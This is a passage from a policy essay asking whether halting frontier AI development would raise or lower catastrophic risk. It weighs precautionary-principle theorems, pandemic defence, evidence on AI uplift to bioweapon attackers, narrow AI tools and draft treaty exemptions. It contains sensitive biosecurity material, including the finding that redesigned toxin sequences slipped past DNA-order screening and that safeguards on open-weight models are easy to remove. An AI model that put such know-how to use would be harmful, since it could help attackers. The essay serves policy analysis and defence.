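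Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof but not its assumptions. He first objects that the theorem requires a list of possible outcomes, whereas precaution may matter most when people cannot list them. For example, nobody foresaw that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer. This objection has less force for AI, because people can list extinction as an outcome even if they cannot list the ways a superintelligence could cause it.

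His second objection is to trade-offs, the assumption that ordinary benefits can compensate for a catastrophe. He argues that defenders of precaution have no reason to accept this assumption, since they single out catastrophes because ordinary benefits cannot compensate for them. He also objects that Peterson's version of precaution compares only the most likely catastrophe from each act. If a halt could lead to extinction through war, a natural pandemic or an engineered one, each might be less likely than extinction by AI even if together they were more likely. Treating all of them as a single outcome, extinction, avoids this problem.

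Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, maintains that he can answer each objection, which Boyer-Kassem disputes. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves two similar theorems from weaker assumptions. He allows for pairs of events where neither is more likely and the two are not equally likely, and for options that people cannot rank. He assumes only that people can pick out at least one acceptable option from any set.

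Stewart's first theorem concerns a rule that compares acts by their overall likelihood of catastrophe. The rule excludes an act if it is more likely than another to end in catastrophe, and excludes neither if they are equally likely to. This conflicts with the principle that, other things being equal, shifting probability from a worse outcome to a better one improves an act. Suppose two policies each have a 10% chance of catastrophe. Under the first, the catastrophe would probably be extinction, while under the second it would probably be a pandemic that kills half of humanity. The rule permits either policy, but the second is clearly better.

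A rule that covers only extinction avoids this example, unless its supporters think some extinctions are worse than others. They could also drop the part of the rule about equally likely catastrophes, as Stewart acknowledges, and use other considerations to decide those cases.

The second theorem uses a version of Peterson's precautionary assumption. Under this assumption, if two options have the same possible outcomes, including a catastrophic one, and none of the outcomes is negligibly unlikely, people may never choose the option that is sufficiently more likely to lead to catastrophe. This conflicts almost immediately with the claim that people may make such a choice for at least one pair of options. A strict defender can reject that claim. The unquantifiability rule already gives no weight to benefits, so its supporters would lose little by rejecting it, but they would then have to refuse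 even enormous benefits whenever the increase in risk was large enough to count.

### Small risks that add up

Most defenders of precaution want to allow some trade-offs and ignore very small risks. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves that both common ways of ignoring small risks cause problems.

The first rewording ignores small differences in the likelihood of catastrophe. Suppose each new generation of AI makes extinction slightly more likely than the last, but never by enough to trigger the rule, and each brings benefits that make up for the increase. If the ranking is transitive, the twentieth generation is at least as good as the first. But the twentieth may be so much more dangerous than the first that the first is better under the rule. Stefánsson's proof assumes that benefits can at least make up for some increase in the risk of catastrophe,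 that preferences are transitive, and that the likelihood can rise enough to trigger the rule. Unlike Peterson, he does not assume that benefits can balance the risk exactly, so he avoids Steel's objection that nobody can identify an exact balance using rough categories such as "good" and "catastrophic".

The other way is to ignore any risk below a fixed threshold. The unquantifiability rule does something similar with its tolerance level *t*. This version is compatible with transitivity. However, Stefánsson proves that, together with a slightly weaker assumption about trade-offs, it conflicts with the principle that one option is at least as good as another overall if it is at least as good in each of its parts and the parts do not affect each other. The proof also assumes that the likelihood of catastrophe can rise from below the threshold to above it.

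A regulator could run into this problem by approving AI training runs one at a time. If *t* is one in a million and each of a thousand independent runs has a risk just below that, she could approve them all and permit a total risk of about one in a thousand. If she instead applied *t* to all the runs together, she might refuse the last one even though it was as safe and useful as the first. Many people would accept this, much as they accept a limit on total pollution. The larger difficulty is that she would have to anticipate every run companies might propose.

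Stefánsson notes that his results do not apply in complete ignorance, when people cannot even judge which outcomes are more likely. They also do not apply to precautionary principles that guide beliefs or the choice of a decision rule. Steel told Stefánsson that he thinks the results identify principles that defenders of precaution must reject. In support of trade-offs, Stefánsson observes that most people endorse AI research despite warnings of catastrophe, because it promises fewer traffic deaths and better medical diagnoses. Supporters of a halt can reply that people should refuse this trade.

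Stewart suggests applying trade-offs and precaution in turn. People first discard any option that does not have the highest expected value under at least one of the probabilities the evidence permits. From the remaining options, they choose the one whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose the chance of extinction is between 1% and 30% with development and between 1% and 5% with a halt, and survival is worth 110 with advanced AI and 100 without it. Each option is best under some permitted probabilities, so both remain. The lowest expected value is 77 for development and 95 for the halt, so the rule selects the halt. If both ranges ran from 0% to 100%, both lowest values would be zero, and the rule would give no reason to prefer either option. The rule can therefore support a halt without an exact probability for either danger, but supporters of a halt need a credible upper limit on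 the danger of halting.

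## Pandemics and other dangers AI might help prevent

Halting AI development would remove or delay any protection that more capable AI could provide, so whether anyone can put an upper limit on the danger of halting depends partly on what that AI would have protected people from. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) writes that a superintelligence that shared human goals could counter new bioweapons and help governments avoid wars. Without it, he says, humanity remains exposed to some existential risk, which he expects to grow as other powerful technologies appear.

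Pandemics are a good test of the argument because we understand the steps of defending against them well enough to ask how much AI would help with each.

### The steps of a pandemic defence

To stop a pandemic with a vaccine or drug, people have to detect the pathogen, then design, test, manufacture and distribute the treatment. In the Covid-19 pandemic, design was by far the fastest step. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Running trials and expanding production took up nearly all of the eleven months in between, so an AI system that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved very little time.

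AI could save much more time against a pathogen for which nobody knows how to make a vaccine. Scientists identified HIV in the early 1980s and still have no vaccine against it. AI might also help them design vaccines against whole families of viruses, so that much of the testing could happen before an outbreak.

Earlier detection could also help a great deal. If infections double every three days, a government that acts two weeks sooner faces about one twenty-fifth as many cases. AI can search genetic data from hospitals and sewage for unfamiliar pathogens. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens, according to Homeland Security News Wire's digest *Our Picks*. But detection only helps if someone collects the samples and officials act on the results. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues about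 the new disease.

Trials are harder to speed up. AI can help researchers choose better candidates and analyse the data, but a trial testing whether a vaccine prevents disease has to run until enough unvaccinated volunteers fall ill. Moderna's main trial began enrolling volunteers in late July 2020, reached its target of about 30,000 in October and had its first results in November. A far more capable system might predict a vaccine's effects so well that regulators would accept smaller trials, but no existing system comes close to that.

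Manufacturers need factories, equipment and raw materials. AI might improve their yields, but it can't quickly supply new factories. Distribution depends heavily on politics. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a Covid vaccine dose, largely because rich countries had bought most of the early supply. Many people in rich countries refused to be vaccinated.

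The British government expects AI to help with several of these steps. It is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an announcement carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The lab is meant to detect threats earlier and speed up the discovery, development and testing of vaccines and treatments. It could pursue many of these aims during a halt, using existing models.

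### How large is the background hazard?

The protection against other dangers that a halt gives up is worth more if those dangers are likely. We can put a credible upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. In a 2019 paper, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall based their estimate on the fact that humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction had been 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had only about a 10% chance of lasting that long. If it had been 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million. They conclude that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the chance of an air crash, and in both cases the future may not resemble the past. Air travel, for example, spreads diseases faster than any means of travel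 our ancestors had.

At the lower of these limits, the risk of human extinction from natural causes during a ten-year halt is below about 1 in 8,700. This limit covers natural pandemics, asteroids and volcanoes together. It applies only to extinction, so it does not rule out a natural pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people.

The same paper says that no such guarantee exists for biological or nuclear warfare, because our ancestors did not face them. Estimates of those risks therefore rest mostly on judgement. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. He warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

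In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) estimated such risks. The median expert on biological risk gave a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.01%. If the risk is the same every year, Ord's estimate implies a chance of about 1 in 300 during a ten-year halt, and the superforecasters' estimate implies about 1 in 80,000. Some of this gap exists because Ord also counts catastrophes that humanity survives without recovering its prospects, but most of it is disagreement that no data can currently resolve.

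Forecasters have also considered much smaller epidemics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey published in 2025, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey that asked 77 superforecasters and experts how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The matching medians are therefore weak evidence that 0.3% is right.

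These figures matter for the third premise of the symmetry objection, that nobody can credibly bound the probability of the catastrophe a halt might lead to. The premise looks false for extinction by a natural pandemic. It is much more plausible for engineered pandemics, but those are also the pandemics that AI may make more likely.

### Does AI help attackers?

Many of the skills needed to develop a vaccine would also help someone develop a weapon. The worry is mainly about people who use AI, since there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a bioweapons project on its own (Homeland Security News Wire, *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*). *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from the end of 2024, found that the available studies were often speculative and suggested no immediate risk from the models of the time. By June 2025, OpenAI expected some of its coming models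 to reach the level its safety framework classes as high risk for biology, according to Fortune (2025).

The best experimental evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

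This doesn't show the models were useless. People with LLMs did better on four of the five tasks, and usually got further through the steps even when they didn't finish. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks.

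The top of that interval is the kind of upper limit that the unquantifiability rule requires, but it applies only to novices using mid-2025 models on separate laboratory tasks. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to carry out a whole project. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The evidence from this trial may also be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing that held people back. They also report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, but nobody has published a repeat of the trial that shows whether this makes novices more successful.

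AI developers also test their own models, and Anthropic judges the results against two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic harm. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind. In June 2026 the company treated its Claude Mythos 5 model as having crossed the lower threshold. It judged that the model fell short of the higher one, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances of success.

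Anthropic reached the same conclusions about a successor model, Claude Mythos 5.1, in its *System Card* (September 2026). Biology experts who tested the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. The model rarely produced new ideas, and it made errors that people without expertise tended to miss. The groups of testers were small, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, although it also hired outside testers.

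One of Anthropic's exercises shows how closely the benefits and dangers are linked. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using LLMs and had 16 hours to plan a defence against a fictional engineered rice disease. In the June exercise, two of the three teams with a general biologist outscored all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of about 72 working days without AI. These results are encouraging for crop protection, but Anthropic counted the exercise as its strongest evidence that the model might be nearing the higher weapons threshold, because it suggested that the model could make up for missing expertise.

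When Anthropic repeated the exercise with the newer model, the specialists scored slightly higher, though graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Both exercises tested written plans, and nobody grew any rice, so they provide evidence about the design step but little about the slower steps that follow.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how particular AI abilities would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

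The experts' forecast doesn't show that the risk is now 1.5%, because they made it before anyone knew the results of the laboratory trial, which used models as good as o3 and found little benefit to novices. When Parry and colleagues asked 65 people from their own survey to forecast again after seeing those results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median was 0.7% when the forecasters were asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of people with LLMs succeeded and only 5% of those without did.

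In the first survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their most capable models closed and protected them against misuse, and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

The first part of that condition does not currently hold. In the interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, the biologist Steph Guerra describes tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. She and her RAND colleagues found that these models were nearly as capable as frontier ones and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove. She stresses that information is only one of many things an attacker would need.

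### Why the sign matters

A halt adds to the danger only if more capable AI would lower the background hazard, however high that hazard already is. Suppose the yearly chance of an engineered catastrophe during a halt is *b*, and that continued development would multiply the number of serious attacks by *a* and the chance that an attack becomes a catastrophe by *d*. The yearly chance with development is then *b* × *a* × *d*. The halt increases the risk from pandemics if *a* × *d* is below 1 and reduces it if *a* × *d* is above 1.

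For example, let *b* be 0.03%, close to what Ord's estimate implies, so that the risk over a ten-year halt is about 0.3%. Suppose that AI development would double the number of serious attacks. If better defences cut the chance that an attack becomes a catastrophe by 60%, the ten-year risk with development would be 0.24%, so a halt would add 0.06 percentage points. If they cut it by only 40%, the risk with development would be 0.36%, so a halt would remove 0.06 percentage points. A critic who cites the full 0.3% as the danger of a halt assumes that AI would have prevented all of these catastrophes without helping any attacker.

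For natural pandemics, *a* is 1 because AI does not make them more likely to arise. AI can be expected to help against them, so a halt would do harm, probably through ordinary deaths and conceivably through a catastrophe that humanity survives. Whether AI raises or lowers the risk overall is uncertain only for pandemics that people cause, by accident or on purpose.

Only the effect of further progress counts, because a halt would not delete the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. A halt that applied only to very large training runs might also not cover specialised biology models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to write working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that these models can be fairly small. A critic could argue that a halt would therefore leave attackers with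 dangerous tools and deny defenders better ones, but it would also leave defenders with their current tools and deny attackers better ones.

More capable AI could raise the risk of a pandemic for some years, then lower it as defences catch up. Once AI can give an attacker useful advice, that advice is available immediately, whereas a new vaccine still has to be tested and manufactured. A pause might reduce the danger if governments used it to build vaccine factories, stockpile protective equipment and screen orders of synthetic DNA, none of which requires a more capable model. A halt of several decades is harder to defend on these grounds, because by then defences would have had time to catch up and people would be going without whatever protection AI could have added.

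Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. The most obvious step is to repeat the novice trial with current models and enough people to detect a modest effect. Researchers could also run a matching trial for defenders, giving some public health laboratories the newest models and others older ones. The laboratories would have to identify an unfamiliar but harmless sample or produce a treatment that works in lab tests. Records from real outbreaks would show how many weeks AI had saved at each step. If the newest models greatly helped defenders but barely helped either novices or experts with the skills an attacker needs, *a* × *d* would probably be below 1.

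Even then, someone would have to use laboratory results to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which also depends on how many people want to cause one and what else stands in their way. Guerra says that the risk of a whole attack is very hard to test. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a longer paper on how far current evaluations are from an estimate of real-world risk. Until evaluations can provide that estimate, it remains plausible that a halt would increase the risk of an engineered pandemic, and about as plausible that it would reduce it. The second premise of the symmetry objection requires only that an increase be plausible.

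### Asteroids, nuclear war and climate change

AI would add little to asteroid defence. Astronomers have already found nearly all near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, and none is on course to hit Earth in the next century. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. Better software might help astronomers find smaller objects sooner, but Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids and comets at only about one in a million over the next century.

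He puts the risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000. Bostrom hopes superintelligence would help countries coordinate to avoid war, and better analysis might prevent a government from mistaking a false alarm for an attack. But governments can already reduce their arsenals without AI, and mostly choose not to. AI could also make war more likely, for instance by helping one country find another's missile submarines, which would give the second country a reason to fire before it lost them.

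Ord's estimate for climate change is also 1 in 1,000. AI might speed up research into batteries, solar cells and fusion, though data centres also use a lot of electricity. Countries could cut most of their emissions with technology they already have, and the main obstacles are cost, construction and political opposition. A halt of a few years would probably make little difference to these obstacles.

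## Narrow AI tools as a substitute for frontier scaling

Supporters of a halt can agree that AI would help protect people from pandemics but deny that a halt would lose much of that help. A halt could still let people use existing models and build narrow AI. If those can supply most of the same defences, a halt would leave humanity only slightly more exposed to pandemics.

This reply targets the second premise of the symmetry objection, that a halt might lead to a catastrophe. Critics would have to describe a catastrophe that more capable general AI would prevent but narrow tools and existing models would not.

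Narrow tools do not have to match all the defences that frontier AI would bring, because frontier AI would also help attackers. In one of the earlier examples, the chance of an engineered pandemic becoming a catastrophe over ten years was 0.3% with a halt and 0.24% with continued development. The 0.3% assumed that defences would not improve during the halt. If narrow tools cut that figure by more than a fifth, after allowing for any misuse of the tools themselves, this risk would be lower with a halt than with development. A cut of a quarter would bring it down to 0.225%, but a cut of a tenth would only bring it down to 0.27%.

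If narrow tools are good enough, a halt could therefore reduce the danger from both pandemics and advanced AI. The second premise could still be true, because some other catastrophe might be preventable only with frontier AI. The reply also doesn't address the worry that a less careful state would take the lead.

### What makes a system narrow

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, is the standard example of narrow AI. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It learned to do this from roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment. Biologists use the shapes to see where an antibody or a drug might attach to a virus. AlphaFold 2 predicts these shapes far better than any person can, but it outputs only the positions of atoms. It can't write a program, order supplies or pursue a plan, so a person has to choose the protein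 and decide what to do with the answer.

Biological design models propose new sequences. ESM3 designs proteins, and Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, writes DNA. Both stay within biology but are much less specialised than AlphaFold 2. Evo 2 learned from genomes across the tree of life, and it can also predict whether a mutation in a human gene is likely to be harmful, although it was not trained specifically for that.

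Narrow biology models can also help attackers. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used protein-design models to rewrite the sequences of toxins and other dangerous proteins. The software that DNA sellers use to check orders missed many of the rewritten versions. After an update, it still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers worked only on computers and made no toxins. To limit misuse, the developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data, but anyone can download the model and train it further on those genomes.

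Restricting AI to narrow tools gives more protection against losing control of it than against misuse. A model that outputs only DNA sequences will not escape its developers and seize power, but a person could use one of those sequences to make a weapon.

Many proposed halts use training compute to decide which systems to stop, but compute is a poor guide to how narrow a system is. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ operations to train. ESM3 took slightly more than 10²⁴, according to its developer. A common rule of thumb estimates a model's training compute as six times its number of parameters (adjustable values) times the number of pieces of data it learns from. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Llama 2, a general language model that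 Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion fragments of text, which gives 8.4 × 10²³. A limit of 10²⁴ would therefore stop ESM3 and Evo 2, which are biology models, but allow Llama 2. The limit of 10²⁵ in the American bill would allow all four.

The line between narrow and general AI is even harder to draw when a general model operates narrow tools. In 2025, Kyle Swanson and colleagues described such a project, the Virtual Lab, in *Nature*. They assigned the roles of different scientists to AI agents based on GPT-4o, a general model from 2024. The agents planned how to adapt antibody fragments to new variants of the Covid virus, using AlphaFold and other specialised programs. They produced 92 designs, and laboratory tests found two with improved binding to recent variants. A regulator could call this system narrow, because specialised programs did much of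 the biology, or general, because a language model ran the project. Either way, it supports the case for a halt, because a halt would not have to prevent people from using existing models such as GPT-4o in this way.

### Where the proposals draw the line

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants developers to build what he calls Tool AI. In "Engineering the future", a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he sorts systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would prohibit those that are high in all three. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is highly capable but narrow, so it would clearly be allowed. Aguirre would also allow a system that answers difficult questions on any subject but takes no action. Such a system is both capable and general, and he thinks systems that combine two of the properties need much more careful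 management.

Aguirre also wants guarantees about anything a tool does without human supervision. A guarantee here means a number for the probability of an event and "a reason to believe that number", which is close to what the unquantifiability rule requires of frontier AI. He hopes developers can provide these guarantees through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as that a person can always shut it down. Programmers can already do this for short programs and simple properties, but Aguirre calls extending it to AI very ambitious. Such proofs would also do little to limit misuse, because a working off switch on a protein-design model doesn't stop its user from designing a toxin.

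Aguirre would let developers combine tools into larger systems that are general and capable as a whole, as long as people can monitor and control how the parts work together. But a company could use the same parts to build a far more autonomous system, so a regulator would have to examine the whole system as well as its parts.

He thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" without artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He points out that some of the most capable systems for scientific prediction are narrow, and that people have barely begun to use the general models they have. He concedes that cures for many diseases would take longer. He is also unsure whether people can manage powerful tools safely, and would restrict their public release.

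In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how likely each answer is to be true. Scientist AI could know about every field, so it would not be narrow, but it would have no goals of its own and no means of acting on the world. Bengio hopes researchers could use it to speed up science and to check whether another AI system's planned action is dangerous.

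Scientist AI might therefore supply defences that narrow tools cannot. But a version good enough to replace frontier models might take as much compute to train, in which case many proposed halts would stop it too. A user could also turn it into something like an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would achieve a goal and then taking that action.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, instead sorts AI by what people use it for. They want developers to develop applications that reduce existential risk sooner, so that these arrive before applications that increase it. Their examples include forecasting tools that warn of new dangers, negotiation tools that help rival countries find agreements, and monitoring systems that detect new pathogens. Developers could speed up this work by collecting better training data, building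 software around existing models, giving the tools more compute, or making them easier to use. They think that even a few months' gain could matter when AI is improving quickly.

Their proposal is only partly a substitute for frontier scaling, because they expect many of these tools to become possible as general AI improves. A halt would remove that source of progress but give people more time for the rest of the work. Some of the tools could also make a halt easier to enforce. For example, governments might accept inspections of their data centres more readily if an AI inspector could check for violations without revealing other secrets.

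Sorting AI by purpose is difficult when one tool has several uses. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that a tool for making binding commitments could help countries keep a treaty or help one of them extort the others. They also note that training a model for one task can improve it at others. A model trained to repair software, for instance, might become better at writing the programs that researchers use to develop more capable AI.

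### Exemptions in the draft treaty

Two papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a worldwide halt, discuss what such a halt should exempt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the more detailed and contains a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Below 10²², which 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take about a week to reach, developers could train what they liked.

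A technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities it considers safe, even above the upper limit. The treaty also permits research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Developers could train another AlphaFold 2 without permission, but successors to ESM3 and Evo 2 would need an exemption. The United States and China could each veto an exemption, so a dispute between them could delay a model that scientists needed during an outbreak.

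It is hard to know in advance whether research on a specific application will advance general capabilities. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a better method for machine translation. A regulator applying the treaty's test might well have approved it. Scher and colleagues themselves cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability about sevenfold. Regulators strict enough to stop the next such discovery would probably also stop some useful work on narrow tools. The treaty's ban on designing more efficient AI chips would make narrow tools more expensive too.

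People could keep running existing models and give them up to 10²³ operations of further training. This would let defenders adapt a current frontier model to a new task, such as recognising unusual pathogens. However, if inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the operators would have to turn the chips off, and any defences running on them would stop.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) would allow narrow AI in biology and medicine during a moratorium that might last decades or longer, and would permit more kinds of AI as scientists came to understand them better. It leaves open how to tell which systems are safe, but suggests looking at how narrow the application is and asking for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe for a particular use.

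Both papers express doubt that defensive technology can keep up with everything advanced AI would make possible. Barnett and Scher think biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. This is a reason to halt before attackers get better AI. But if Barnett and Scher are right about biological weapons, narrow tools may also fail to protect people from attackers who use existing models.

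### Discoveries by general models

A halt would sacrifice more benefits if general models could make discoveries that specialised tools could not. In September 2026, Anthropic said its general model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). But a Copenhagen group says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). If the group is right, Claude may still have saved time, but the case is weak evidence that a general model can open up a new area of biology by itself.

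In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors. The checked proofs are better evidence of the model's ability, as long as the formal statements match what the manuscripts claim. Still, mathematics differs greatly from pandemic defence, where researchers must run experiments to find out whether an idea works. Better theorem-proving might help more with computer security, by letting programmers prove that important software is free of certain flaws.

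Neither case shows how well specialised tools would have done. The trial of public health laboratories suggested earlier could help test this by including a group with an older general model and the best narrow tools. If that group did nearly as well as a group with the newest models, the case for substitution would be much stronger. Claude and OpenAI's unreleased model already exist, so a halt that began now would forgo only what later models could add.

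### Which defences need stronger general models?

Existing or narrow AI can do much of the work of designing treatments and detecting threats. In 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, South Korea approved a Covid vaccine based on a protein particle that scientists at the University of Washington had designed with specialised software. Narrow programs can also screen DNA orders and sewage samples.

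Existing models are also useful for defending computers. In August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for systems that combine language models with conventional security software. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws.

Defenders may need stronger models if attackers have them. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders should build AI agents that can break into systems, test them in isolated networks, and use what they learn to train purely defensive agents. The paper also argues that safeguards on commercial models will not stop attackers who control open-weight ones. This is a serious problem for a halt that only some countries observe, because attackers could get newer models from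 the others. If every developer stopped, attackers would keep the models they had, and defenders could use models at least as good.

Stronger general models may also be necessary for problems with little data. AlphaFold 2 learned from 170,000 known protein structures, but there is no comparable collection of successful HIV vaccines or of wars that diplomats prevented. To solve such problems, a system might have to combine evidence from several fields, propose an experiment and change its approach when the experiment fails. It is hard to be sure which problems need a general model, though, and AlphaFold 2's accuracy surprised many of the biologists who had spent years on protein structure.

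Forethought also hopes that AI can automate research into AI safety, which would probably require very capable general models. But this research mainly protects people from advanced AI, so it is less urgent during a halt. It matters more if the halt will end only when scientists know how to build superintelligence safely, because human researchers might take decades to find out. Scher and colleagues doubt that automation would solve this, since an AI capable of the research might itself be too dangerous to build.

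Many other defences depend mainly on money, organisation and political will. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across England by exploiting a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Finding the flaw sooner would have helped little unless they had updated their computers. Vaccine trials and manufacturing are slow for reasons that better AI would only partly remove.

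The critic's best example is probably an engineered virus that attackers could make with existing tools and that nobody knows how to vaccinate against. More capable general AI might find a vaccine where narrow tools had failed. But even without a vaccine or an understanding of the virus, good respirators and filtered indoor air reduce the spread of any airborne virus, and governments could pay for both during a halt.

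## Ceding the lead to less careful states

A halt might also give the lead in AI to a state that takes less care than the one that stopped. Critics usually have in mind an American halt and a Chinese rival, because every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, with Chinese developers some months behind. Their worry combines four premises:

1. Rivals would continue to train more capable models.
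2. They would overtake the country that halted.
3. They would be less careful than that country.
4. The result would be worse than if the leader had continued.

All four premises have to be true. If a critic gives each one a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is only about 24%. But the symmetry objection requires only a realistic path from a halt to catastrophe, and 24% would be more than enough.

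### Would rivals continue?

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay with a three-part plan for slowing AI development in the United States and globally. His main reason, quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, is that he thinks developers could greatly reduce the danger if they had an extra year or two to work on making AI pursue the goals people intend before models became critically capable. Anthropic committed to the first part of the plan without waiting for anyone else, and will give outside evaluators the same access to its systems that employees have. Elon Musk replied that Amodei was right, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for slower development.

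President Trump refused, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the world, and Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, accused the advocates of a slowdown of fearmongering and malicious competition.

The behaviour of Chinese developers is better evidence than Guo's criticism, which does not reveal what Beijing would do if American companies stopped. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has responded to tighter American chip rules by trying to rent more computing power in Europe, and it plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to Reuters' sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A company that goes to this much trouble to keep training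 is unlikely to stop because its competitors have. The first premise is therefore very plausible if only the United States halts.

### How far behind are Chinese developers?

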